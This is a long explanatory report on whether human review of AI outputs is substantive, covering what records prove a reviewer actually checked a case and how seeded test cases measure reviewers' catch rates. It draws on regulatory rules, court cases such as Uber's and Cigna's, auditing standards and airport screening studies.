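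The calculation treats a second review as a safeguard whose value the company can estimate. Critics object that organisations rarely use human review that way. Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do the checking these policies expect. He says the policies therefore legitimise flawed and controversial systems and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those systems cause.

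In a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected to a risk score that a judge had considered at his sentencing. He argued that he couldn't challenge its accuracy because the company that produced it kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because it reasoned that a judge could weigh the score against other information and disagree with it. The court relied on this discretion without evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

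The reviewer can also take the blame. If the drug company misses a serious report, managers can point to the person who signed off, and the vendor can say that its system only gave advice. Adding a second reviewer gives them another person to blame, and may make the process look twice as safe even if the second check catches very little.

Green's argument is hardest to answer when the AI is better at the task than the people checking it. Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to notice when it is wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen showed people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Even with the score, participants predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't reliably judge their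 own accuracy or the algorithm's. They were laypeople, so judges might do better. But the drug company's reviewer who makes 162 correct labels wrong while correcting ten is in a similar position, and only the seriousness of a missed report justifies her work.

#### The financial regulators' doubts

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). They considered checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, and wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process.

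Banks and insurers had raised similar doubts with the Bank of England in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. These firms would save money if regulators expected fewer human checks, so their opinion deserves some caution. The Bank has less obvious reason to favour cheap oversight, but in June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, also called relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

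The officials were talking about generative AI and agents. An agent may take thousands of connected actions before anyone can read the first, whereas the drug company's letters can wait a day. The regulators also still see a role for human approval. The FSB's final guidance in October called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Together, these statements are an argument for reviewing selected cases and against using a reviewer as the main control.

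#### Delay

Even an accurate second review can do harm if it takes too long. A week in the second reviewer's queue takes up almost half of the 15 days the drug company has to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction. Delay also harms a patient waiting for an insurer to approve an operation, even if both reviewers eventually approve it. The £15 in the calculation covers the reviewer's work but not the harm caused by delay.

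### Why keep a person in the decision?

One reply to Green is that somebody must be answerable for each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that a person is responsible in more than name only if the system's behaviour can be traced to them and they understood it and could influence it. A clerk who confirms hundreds of labels an hour doesn't meet that condition, but the manager who chose the threshold and set the clerk's workload may. Accountability is therefore a good reason to name the person in charge of the process, but a weaker one for adding a second reviewer to every case.

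One good argument for case-by-case review is that people can notice facts the system never received. Australia's Robodebt scheme often treated annual income as if it had been earned evenly through the year, which was wrong for many casual workers. A second official could see the mistake at once from the payslips, but not from the calculation alone.

There is some evidence that staff can spot wrong algorithmic scores in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The screeners, who also had information from the call and the family's records, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. This is a counterexample to the claim that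 people can't oversee algorithms, though it comes from one office and one fault.

The last reply is that people have a right to be heard. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain her situation to a person who can change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. Green answers that many people lack the knowledge or the means to ask for a review. That is a good reason to make reviews easier to get, and perhaps automatic for the most serious refusals, but a hearing is still worth something to those who ask. The right to be heard matters little for side-effect reports, because the company isn't judging the person who wrote the letter.

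### Alternatives to a second reviewer

Green would have most of the scrutiny happen before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. It could then go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved that justification through a democratic process. A private company has no electorate to consult, but it could meet the requirement for evidence by testing its reviewers on old misclassified reports before relying on them.

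After the system is tested, someone still has to monitor it in use. Through monitoring, the drug company could learn that the AI had started to miss more reports after doctors changed the way they wrote letters, a pattern that a reviewer reading one letter at a time might never notice. But monitoring would help future patients more than the one whose letter the company had already misfiled. It would also still need human judgement, because people would have to work out the right labels for a sample of reports.

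The remaining alternative is not to use the AI, which Green wants agencies to consider seriously, but this also has risks. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB's October report tells financial firms to recognise "the risks of not adopting AI", including a weaker ability to detect cyber threats. At the drug company, the AI and the first reviewer together miss 15 of the 1,000 serious reports, if whoever checks the flagged letters doesn't wrongly clear any. It would be surprising if staff reading all 10,000 letters unaided did as well, since they could miss no more than 1.5% of the serious ones.

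The comparison could easily give a different result for a weaker system. If managers think an AI is too dangerous to use for a task without a second reviewer, and tests show that the second reviewer catches only a third of the errors that reach her, they shouldn't use the AI for that task.

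## What proves that a particular review was substantive?

The best proof that someone properly reviewed a case is a record, made at the time, of the judgement they reached from the evidence before seeing the AI's answer. A signature is much weaker proof, because a reviewer can sign without opening the file. Agreement with the AI proves almost nothing if the AI is usually right.

A company may need this proof years later, when a rejected applicant goes to court or when a patient turns out to have died from a reaction that two people labelled non-serious. By then the reviewers probably won't remember the case, and they may have left the company.

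### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's rules on automated decisions contain an unusually explicit list of evidence on whether an AI output "materially influenced" a decision, meaning that it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The state's Act applies only where the output had that influence. This test doesn't quite measure how well a person reviewed the case, since a careful recruiter may still give an AI score some weight. But a company that claims the score didn't matter has to show what its recruiter relied on instead.

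The company starts at a disadvantage under the rules adopted in November 2026. An output may count as a material influence if the decision-maker reviewed it, if someone used it to filter, organise or narrow the information she considered, or if it determined the decision without meaningful human involvement. *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, summarises the rules this way and gives the example of an employer that uses AI to rank several hundred applicants. If the hiring manager looks at the ranking and mainly interviews people near the top, the ranking may still have materially influenced the outcome, even though she makes the final choice herself.

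A company can rebut the presumption with evidence. In the October draft, according to Mondaq, the relevant evidence included whether the decision-maker:

- consulted the output at all;
- independently analysed substantial primary evidence, such as the applicant's work samples;
- had the expertise and authority to reach or change the decision;
- applied a consistent threshold, such as a minimum grade;
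- reached a decision that differed from the output.

The draft also made the company's own paperwork relevant, so a manual that tells staff to treat the score as authoritative would hurt the company's case. A system that processes data no person could reasonably review or replicate would also hurt it, because the recruiter could not check the score against its sources. The state adopted the final rules six weeks later, so a company should compare this list with the adopted wording before relying on it.

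This list omits the strongest item from an earlier version, proof that the decision-maker had "recorded an independent judgment" before the output became available to her. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test for comment. The first accepted that proof. The second focused on whether she had reviewed substantial other information, whether the outcome was consistent with that information, and whether she had the authority and understanding to decide.

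The department chose the second version for its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) noted this with approval in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. A judgement recorded in advance should still help, because the October draft also accepted other evidence made at the time of the decision. But the department would have done better to name this kind of record explicitly, because a time-stamped answer is much easier to verify than a manager's statement that she thought for herself.

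#### Does the presumption punish accurate reviewers?

Crenshaw objected that the October draft confused correlation with causation. Its presumption applied when a decision-maker had reviewed the output and made a decision consistent with it, even if she was a trained reviewer who had reached the same answer on independent grounds. In his view, this penalises accuracy and removes a reason to have people review decisions.

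He is right that a careful reviewer will usually agree with a good system. At the fictitious drug company, a reviewer who made no mistakes would agree with 99.4% of the "non-serious" labels, so a similar presumption there would cover nearly all of her work. But it would also cover all the work of a colleague who agreed without reading, so someone has to tell the two apart. The company can do that more easily than the applicant or the state, because it controls the software and keeps the records.

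Worse, the presumption may lead managers to want a few overrides for show if departing from the output helps the company's case. An unnecessary override can harm the person it concerns. Barnes & Thornburg's account of the adopted rules doesn't mention the condition that the decision match the output. If the state dropped that condition, every reviewer who looks at a score starts under the presumption, including one who then rejects the score.

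Mondaq reports that the October draft also required the notice sent after an adverse decision to describe any human reviewers' part in the decision and state whether the system had denied the applicant automatically. A company that tells an applicant "a recruiter reviewed your application" should already have a record that supports the claim.

### How claims of review have failed

Regulators and courts have already tested several organisations' claims that people reviewed their automated decisions. The evidence that mattered was different in each case.

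#### UK recruiters: the candidates nobody looked at

The ICO, the UK regulator, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that the evidence indicated most of the employers it examined were using recruitment software to make solely automated decisions. These employers believed that the software only supported decisions. It analysed applications and skills tests and gave each candidate a score for "fit". Hiring managers were supposed to review the scores on a dashboard and choose who went through to the next stage.

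The decisive evidence was how managers treated low-scoring candidates. The ICO frequently found signs that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' scores or answers, and employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applicants.

In the ICO's case study, a manager can see each candidate's answers and overall score of red, amber or green. She was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, may review some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped these rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

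The manager in this case study has access to the evidence, has suitable training and presses the button herself. Her employer could document all three and still have no meaningful human involvement in the rejections. She might also have carefully weighed every green candidate's answers, but proof of that would not show how she reviewed the rejected candidates, so the employer needs evidence for each candidate.

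The regulator's example of meaningful involvement differs mainly in how much the recruiter reviews. The recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult material such as CVs, and then decides about each candidate. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely. UK law generally allows this if the employer provides the required safeguards. An employer that does so may be in a better legal position than one that omits the safeguards because it wrongly believes its managers are reviewing everyone.

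#### Uber: two reviewers nobody knew anything about

Uber told the Dutch courts that when its software flagged a driver for possible fraud, staff on a specialist risk team investigated. It said two of them had to agree before it closed the driver's account, and a third decided if they disagreed. A district court accepted this explanation in March 2021.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept that Uber's human review was substantive, because Uber described a procedure but gave little evidence of what anyone had done in these drivers' cases. Uber had not explained what qualifications the reviewers had or how much they knew, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

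A conversation with the driver would have been useful evidence because it leaves a trace that is hard to produce without engaging with the case, and because it gives the reviewer information the software doesn't have. For example, a driver accused of letting someone else use his account might explain that he had shaved off his beard. Having a second reviewer didn't help Uber's defence because the company couldn't show that either reviewer had considered anything except the signal.

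#### Cigna and UnitedHealth: speed and targets

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A Cigna system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that the company would pay for, and doctors signed the denials for mismatched claims in batches.

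Cigna replied that the process sped up payments for routine procedures and applied only after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. A better argument is that a doctor learns nothing by opening the patient's file if a mismatch alone settles the claim. That supports automating the decision openly, but it doesn't support saying that a doctor used medical judgement on each claim, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds.

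Patients sued in California. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others continue, partly because their plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Having promised a doctor's judgement, the company had to provide it, so the speed of the reviews became legally important.

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another US insurer, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used these estimates to cut off care despite knowing that more than 90% of appealed refusals were overturned. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of all refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide.

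In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length its software predicted. If staff had to meet this target on average across their patients, they could extend one stay only by shortening another. Such a target would undermine any claim that staff were free to disagree with the software, however carefully they documented each case.

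In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judges in both insurance cases ruled only on whether the lawsuits could go ahead, not on whether anyone's review was a token one. Anyone citing either case should check what has happened in it since.

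### What should the record contain?

A reviewer's record should let a stranger reconstruct how she reached her answer. For each case, the drug company should keep:

1. the evidence she had, and which documents she opened;
2. the order in which she saw it, including when the AI's label, score or highlighting appeared;
3. the label she chose before seeing the AI's, locked so that nobody can change it;
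4. her reasons, whether she agreed with the AI or not;
5. the time she started, recorded her first label and finished;
6. her name, her training at that date and whether she could change the label without anyone's approval;
7. the version of the AI system, its threshold, and the output as it appeared on her screen;
8. the final label, and what happened to it afterwards.

The order of the entries matters because seeing the AI's label first can anchor a reviewer's judgment. If the label was already on the screen when the reviewer opened the letter at 10:14, her reason may just explain the AI's answer. The label can't have anchored her if she recorded "non-serious" before seeing it.

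If a company asks reviewers for reasons only when they override the AI, it will have no explanation for the cases most likely to cause trouble later. All 50 of the drug company's missed reports are labelled "non-serious", so a reviewer who lets one through does so by agreeing with the AI. A useful reason for agreeing names something in the letter that might have suggested the case was serious and explains why it didn't change the reviewer's mind, whereas "no serious symptoms" would fit any of the 8,150 letters.

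At 30 seconds each, writing these 8,150 reasons would take about 68 hours, or eight and a half working days on top of the 82 needed to read the pile. The company could instead ask for a full reason on a random tenth of the reports, choosing each one only after the reviewer has locked her label. This would take less than a day and show how she generally works, but most of the reports that someone might later dispute would have no written reason.

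The company should store the AI's output as well as the version number, because it may be unable to reproduce what the reviewer saw. A supplier may retire a model within a year or two, and some language models give different answers to the same question. If the company discovers that one version often misread handwritten letters, it can use the stored version numbers to find every letter that version labelled and have someone read them again.

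A job description is weak evidence of a reviewer's authority, since the advisers in the Polish job centres also had authority on paper. The last item on the list is better evidence. A reviewer had very little authority in practice if a supervisor reversed most of her changes without looking at the letters.

#### Two records of the same review

Suppose a woman writes to the drug company about a rash that appeared two days after she started a new medicine. On the second page she mentions that she "was at the hospital on Tuesday". The AI labels the letter non-serious, which is correct because she had gone for an appointment booked months earlier and went home the same afternoon. Two reviewers could agree with the label and leave these records.

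| Entry | Token record | Substantive record |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | "Safety team", shared login | Named reviewer, trained in the seriousness criteria, can change the label herself |
| Evidence opened | None recorded | Both pages of the letter; note of a call to the patient's doctor |
| First label | None | Non-serious, locked at 10:19 |
| AI's label | On screen from the start | Shown at 10:19, after the first label |
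| AI system | "AI tool" | Version, threshold, score and label as displayed |
| Time | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Reason | "Agree with AI" | "Page 2 mentions hospital. Doctor confirms a planned outpatient visit, no admission. Rash cleared without treatment." |
| Final label | Non-serious | Non-serious |

Both reviewers gave the right answer, so an audit that compared only the final labels would rate them equally. The difference between them would matter if the patient in the next letter had been at the hospital because doctors admitted her overnight. The first reviewer would probably have clicked "agree" again.

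The token record doesn't quite prove that nobody read the letter, because the reviewer might have read it earlier on paper or discussed it with a colleague. But the company can't show that she did either of these, and the drivers won their appeal largely because Uber couldn't show what its reviewers had done.

### What the law requires systems to record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and changes to the system, and help the organisations involved monitor how it works. For most high-risk systems, the article doesn't list particular entries or expressly require a log of what a human reviewer opened, how long the review took or why the reviewer agreed.

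The rule for remote biometric identification is more specific. The logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A regulator could therefore find out which two guards confirmed that a shopper was on a banned list, but not necessarily whether the second guard had seen the first one's answer, because the logs don't have to include the order in which the guards saw things.

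Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Disputes can last much longer. The Uber drivers went to court in 2020 and won their appeal in April 2023, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have little left by the time a judge asked for them. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the company using the system may not control them, so it should make sure its contract lets it obtain them after the contract ends.

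These logging duties start on the same delayed dates as the other duties for high-risk systems. They will probably apply to the drug company's scoring of job applicants but not to its sorting of side-effect reports.

#### Part 11: who changed what, and when

For side-effect reports in the United States, the more relevant rule is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers electronic records that other FDA rules require a company to keep. One of those rules requires the holder of a drug's approval to keep records for ten years of the side effects it knows about.

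Part 11 requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that records when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information. If a reviewer changes "serious" to "non-serious", an inspector should be able to see both entries. The company must keep the trail for as long as the record.

An electronic signature under Part 11 must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. Each signature must belong to one person, which rules out the shared login in the token record. The company also needs controls that stop people signing or altering records without authority. Since 2003, FDA has chosen not to strictly enforce some Part 11 requirements, including the one on audit trails, but companies must still follow the record-keeping rules that apply to their products.

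Part 11 provides good evidence that nobody tampered with a record, but that doesn't show that somebody reviewed the case. Its audit trail has to capture only actions that create, change or delete something, so it doesn't have to show that a reviewer opened a letter. A reviewer who reads both pages and agrees with the AI can leave the same trail as one who signs immediately, apart from the time. The drug company could comply fully with Part 11 and still need its own record of the first label, the documents opened and the reasons.

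### What a record can't prove

Logs are more useful for ruling out a substantive review than for proving one. If a doctor spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, she didn't read the patient's file. But a log showing five minutes on a letter establishes only that the document was open, and the reviewer may have read it twice or been doing something else. Even real effort doesn't prove that the check was good, since people in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after researching them.

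A company also can't log an AI system it doesn't know about. Barnes & Thornburg warns employers that recruiters and managers may use public chatbots on their own initiative. If a reviewer pastes a letter into a chatbot on her phone and enters its answer as her own first judgement, the record still looks ideal. A rule against this is worth having but hard to enforce.

To find out whether a reviewer would have noticed a wrong answer, the company has to give her cases whose answers it already knows. A detailed record of a correct answer doesn't show this.

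An auditor can learn more from many review records than from one. The reason "no admission, rash resolved" is unremarkable on one letter, but the same wording on 300 letters in a day suggests copying. The auditor can also compare how long a reviewer spends on short and long letters. If the reviewer spends 40 seconds on both a two-line email and a nine-page medical history, she probably isn't reading the history.

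#### Reasons written afterwards

A reason written after a complaint is weak evidence, even if the reviewer is honest. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. On some trials, the experimenters secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

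Choosing a face is a trivial decision compared with classifying a side-effect report, so the rate may not apply to reviewers. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as proof of how someone decided. A reviewer who accepted the AI's label without much thought might sincerely explain a year later that the rash had seemed mild. Investigators should still ask her, because she may remember something useful, but the company should date her answer and store it as a separate entry.

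#### Reasons written by AI

A specific reason used to be decent evidence that somebody had read the letter, because it was hard to write one otherwise. A language model can now read all 8,150 letters and write a plausible reason for each, quoting the right page. If the software drafts the reason and the reviewer clicks "accept", the record may look better than one she wrote herself but be weaker evidence that she reviewed the letter.

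The rules don't always stop software from helping with a review. According to Mondaq, the October draft of Colorado's rules let tools that only summarise or draft text help with a human review that an applicant had requested. The ban on AI help in the adopted version may be stricter. Where drafting by software is lawful, the company should at least record which words the software wrote.

The safest approach is for the reviewer to type a short reason herself before she sees any AI output. It doesn't need to be well written. A manager could also pick a letter at random each day and ask her what in it would have changed her answer. She should find that easy if she has just read the letter, but may not if she accepted a drafted reason.

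#### Watching the reviewers

All this evidence comes from recording people at work, and a company can easily record too much. It could track a reviewer's mouse, film her screen or follow her eyes to prove that she looked at page two. In Europe, it would then have to justify the monitoring under the same data-protection law that gives applicants their rights, and show that less intrusive records wouldn't be enough.

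Monitoring can also make review times less reliable as evidence. Some reviewers will leave easy letters open for two minutes if they know that anything shorter looks suspicious, and some will hurry through hard ones if they know that managers compare their speeds. Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it slightly increased stress. Most of those workers weren't reviewing AI classifications, but the result gives little reason to expect that closer monitoring would make reviewers more careful.

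The drug company can collect most of the evidence it needs without cameras or mouse tracking if its reviewing software stores the two labels, the reason, the documents opened and a few timestamps. It should keep this evidence separate from decisions about pay and promotion. The quality department could look at one reviewer's times when it investigates a complaint or an odd pattern, while her team leader sees only the team's monthly total.

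## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch errors?

The most direct test is to place cases with known wrong labels among a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she corrects. Override counts, agreement with an expert and review times are also useful, but each can make a reviewer look more or less careful than she is. The fictitious drug company needs to test its reviewer with planted errors because it has so far only assumed that she catches 35 of the 50 serious reports that the AI labelled non-serious.

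### A well-designed check and a working one

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because managers review a company's accounts and then sign to say that they did. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, requires them in its standard *AS 2201* to test both the design and the operation of such checks. A check is well designed if it would catch important errors when competent people with enough authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if such people actually carry it out that way.

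In the drug company's blind review, the reviewer locks her own label before she sees the AI's. The review is well designed by this standard, but she could follow the procedure exactly and still lock "non-serious" on every letter after three seconds.

The standard also ranks the evidence an auditor can collect about whether a check works. From weakest to strongest, the methods are asking people, watching them, inspecting documents and carrying out the check again. A detailed record of a review is a document, so inspecting it is weaker evidence than repeating the review. Collecting thousands of these records adds little, because the AI was right about 8,100 of the 8,150 letters, so nearly all the records show what the reviewer does when there is no error to catch.

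PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warns that verifying a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. Auditors also can't infer that a check works just because nobody has found any errors, and neither can a drug company that has never heard of a missed report. In 46 of 309 audits, inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls, and poor testing of management reviews was one of the frequent failings.

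Two other points in AS 2201 apply to AI review. Testing over a longer period gives more evidence than testing over a shorter one, and it takes less evidence to conclude that a check is failing than that it works.

An article on Mondaq applies the auditors' distinction to policies that promise human review of AI output. It separates the promise from the mechanism that carries it out, such as the reviewer's time and authority, and from evidence that the mechanism operated.

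### Counting overrides

If the company knows roughly how often the AI is wrong, it can calculate how many overrides to expect:

expected overrides = AI errors × catch rate + correct labels × false-override rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate is the share of correct labels that the reviewer changes. If a set of labels contains 50 errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of them and never changes a correct label should record about 35 overrides.

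If she recorded three errors, that would be strong evidence of token review. Even a reviewer who caught just one error in five would record ten on average, and three or fewer less than 1% of the time.

A small sample is much less informative. A reviewer with a 70% catch rate would record no overrides in 200 letters about 42% of the time. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for overseeing AI in software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing. That holds for the whole pile, but 200 letters are only two days' work. The reviewer would have to read about 700, or seven days' worth, before the chance of recording no overrides fell below 5%. These figures assume that she never changes a correct label. If she normally changed 2% of them, she would record about four more overrides in 200 letters, and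 recording none would be suspicious.

A high override count is harder to interpret because wrong overrides also raise it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases as well as counting overrides. The company should have an expert check the overrides, which is practical because there are so few.

A real company also wouldn't know that the pile contains 50 errors. Suppose experts reread 2,000 random letters and found 12 mislabelled ones. The whole pile could plausibly contain between 25 and 85 errors, so a reviewer with a 70% catch rate could be expected to correct between 18 and 60. Three overrides would still be far below that range, but 20 would be inconclusive.

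According to Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, the UK regulator, the ICO, wanted monitoring reports in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition protects careful reviewers, who also agree with nearly all the labels when the AI is usually right.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer that the company places among real work. The catch rate is the number of seeded errors the reviewer corrects divided by the number she sees. To measure false overrides, the company must also include control letters with correct labels and divide the number she changes by the number she sees.

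Without the controls, a reviewer who marked every letter "serious" would get a perfect score. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and point out that overseers can introduce errors of their own. In the most demanding form of effective oversight they describe, people correct the AI's errors and trust it when it works well, so that the two together do better than either alone. A catch rate measures whether reviewers correct the AI's errors, but not whether they trust it when it is right.

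#### How many seeded cases are enough?

If a reviewer catches all of 59 seeded errors, the company can be 95% confident that she misses fewer than 5% of errors like them. A reviewer who misses 5% has about a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of catching all 59. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, the company needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *m*) seeded errors, rounded up, and the reviewer has to catch every one.

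| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded errors needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | 9 |
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |

If a reviewer misses one error, showing that her miss rate is below 5% takes 93 cases instead of 59. Most reviewers won't come close to a perfect score, and the test can only place their catch rate within a range. A reviewer who catches 41 of 59 errors has a measured catch rate of 69%, but her real rate could plausibly be from 57% to 80%.

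A team's combined results are more precise than any one reviewer's. If four reviewers each see 15 seeded errors, the 60 combined results give a useful estimate of how often the team catches errors, but 15 results give only a very rough estimate for each reviewer. The team estimate may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the review works, but not for a manager who wants to know who needs training.

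#### What airports have learned

Airports have used seeded cases to test screeners for decades. Their threat image projection systems insert pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

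They first measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that comes from real differences in skill instead of luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Reliability rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times as many images the screener sees:

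new reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Doubling the images from 100 to 200 therefore raises reliability from 0.70 to about 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training. On average over the four years, scores needed 214 images per half-year to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. In the last half-year, no screener saw enough images to reach 0.9.

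Reliable scores can still measure the wrong skill, so the researchers compared them with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images, probably because some images were unrealistically easy.

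This is the best validation of seeded testing discussed here. It supports using the scores to compare people or track a team over time, but not telling a regulator that a score of 90% means reviewers catch 90% of real errors. The data come from one airport, and an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation with covert tests in one data set but not in another.

The scores became less useful as screeners improved, because screeners differed less as the average score approached 90%. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same images repeatedly rather than from better skill, and the researchers couldn't separate the two. They advise replacing the images that nearly everyone detects.

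#### How often should test letters appear?

At the airport, 2.9% of bags had a projected threat. To match that rate, the drug company would have to add about 243 mislabelled letters to the 8,150, before adding any controls. The reviewer would need about two and a half days to read the 243 letters. One in 29 of all the letters she read would have a wrong label, instead of one in 163.

Seeding letters with known errors should itself make the reviewer more likely to catch real ones, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. This is one reason airports do it. If the company seeded letters for only one week a year, it would measure how she works when errors are more common and learn little about the other 51 weeks. Seeding at a steady rate all year avoids this. If she reviewed 100 letters a day and 2.9% were seeded, she would see 59 seeded errors in about 20 working days.

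#### What should the test letters contain?

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of test items that represent what screeners need to find, and accounting for each image's difficulty. The drug company's library should likewise include typed and handwritten letters, short and long ones, and some that mention the night in hospital on the first page and others that mention it only on the last.

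Recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers show how to control the difficulty of a reviewer test, although their scores are not evidence of how well human reviewers perform. For each paper, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy to measure false alarms and spread twelve planted errors across three other copies, so that no copy had an unrealistic number. It graded each error as subtle, clear or blatant.

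Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A company that tests its reviewers only on contradictions could therefore miss a serious weakness. It should also include letters that imply a hospital stay without using the word "hospital", such as one saying that the patient "couldn't go home until Friday". Litvak didn't measure false alarms and doesn't know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Every test that uses planted errors has this second limitation to some degree.

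Letters the AI actually mislabelled are better test material than invented ones. Ghanem proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on a system's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. Suppose the drug company's reviewer misses 30% of the AI's real errors but only 15% of the invented ones. The ratio is 2, and a test that used only invented letters would show a catch rate of 85%, when she catches only 70% of the AI's real errors.

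Even a library of real errors may make the test too easy, because it contains only errors that somebody eventually found. The company can partly correct for this by having experts thoroughly reread a random sample of letters and adding any errors they find to the library.

#### Keeping test letters out of official records

If a reviewer correctly changes a test letter to "serious", the company must not send the imaginary patient's reaction to the regulator. A false report could also distort the company's own safety data. The company should write or adapt separate test letters, because altering a real patient's letter could damage a genuine report.

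The procedure could work like this:

1. The test administrator removes personal details from an old letter, gives it a plausible date and case number, and lists the number in a register that reviewers can't open.
2. The letter arrives in the reviewer's ordinary queue with the AI's old label, which the software shows or hides as it would for any other letter.
3. When she has locked her final label, the software finds the number in the register, stores her result separately and tells her that the letter was a test.
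4. The software stops the letter before it reaches the safety database or the regulator.
5. Every day, someone checks that each real letter which entered the queue also left it, and that no test letter did.

The last step guards against blocking a real patient's report, which is a worse mistake than sending a false one. The software would block a real report if somebody listed the letter as a test. A person should check every blocked letter against the library before the company discards it. The company should also keep the register so that it can explain the missing case numbers to an inspector.

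The organisation also has to plan for reviewers checking test letters with people outside it. If the reviewer telephones the patient's doctor, the administrator has to answer with a prepared reply, or the call will reveal the test.

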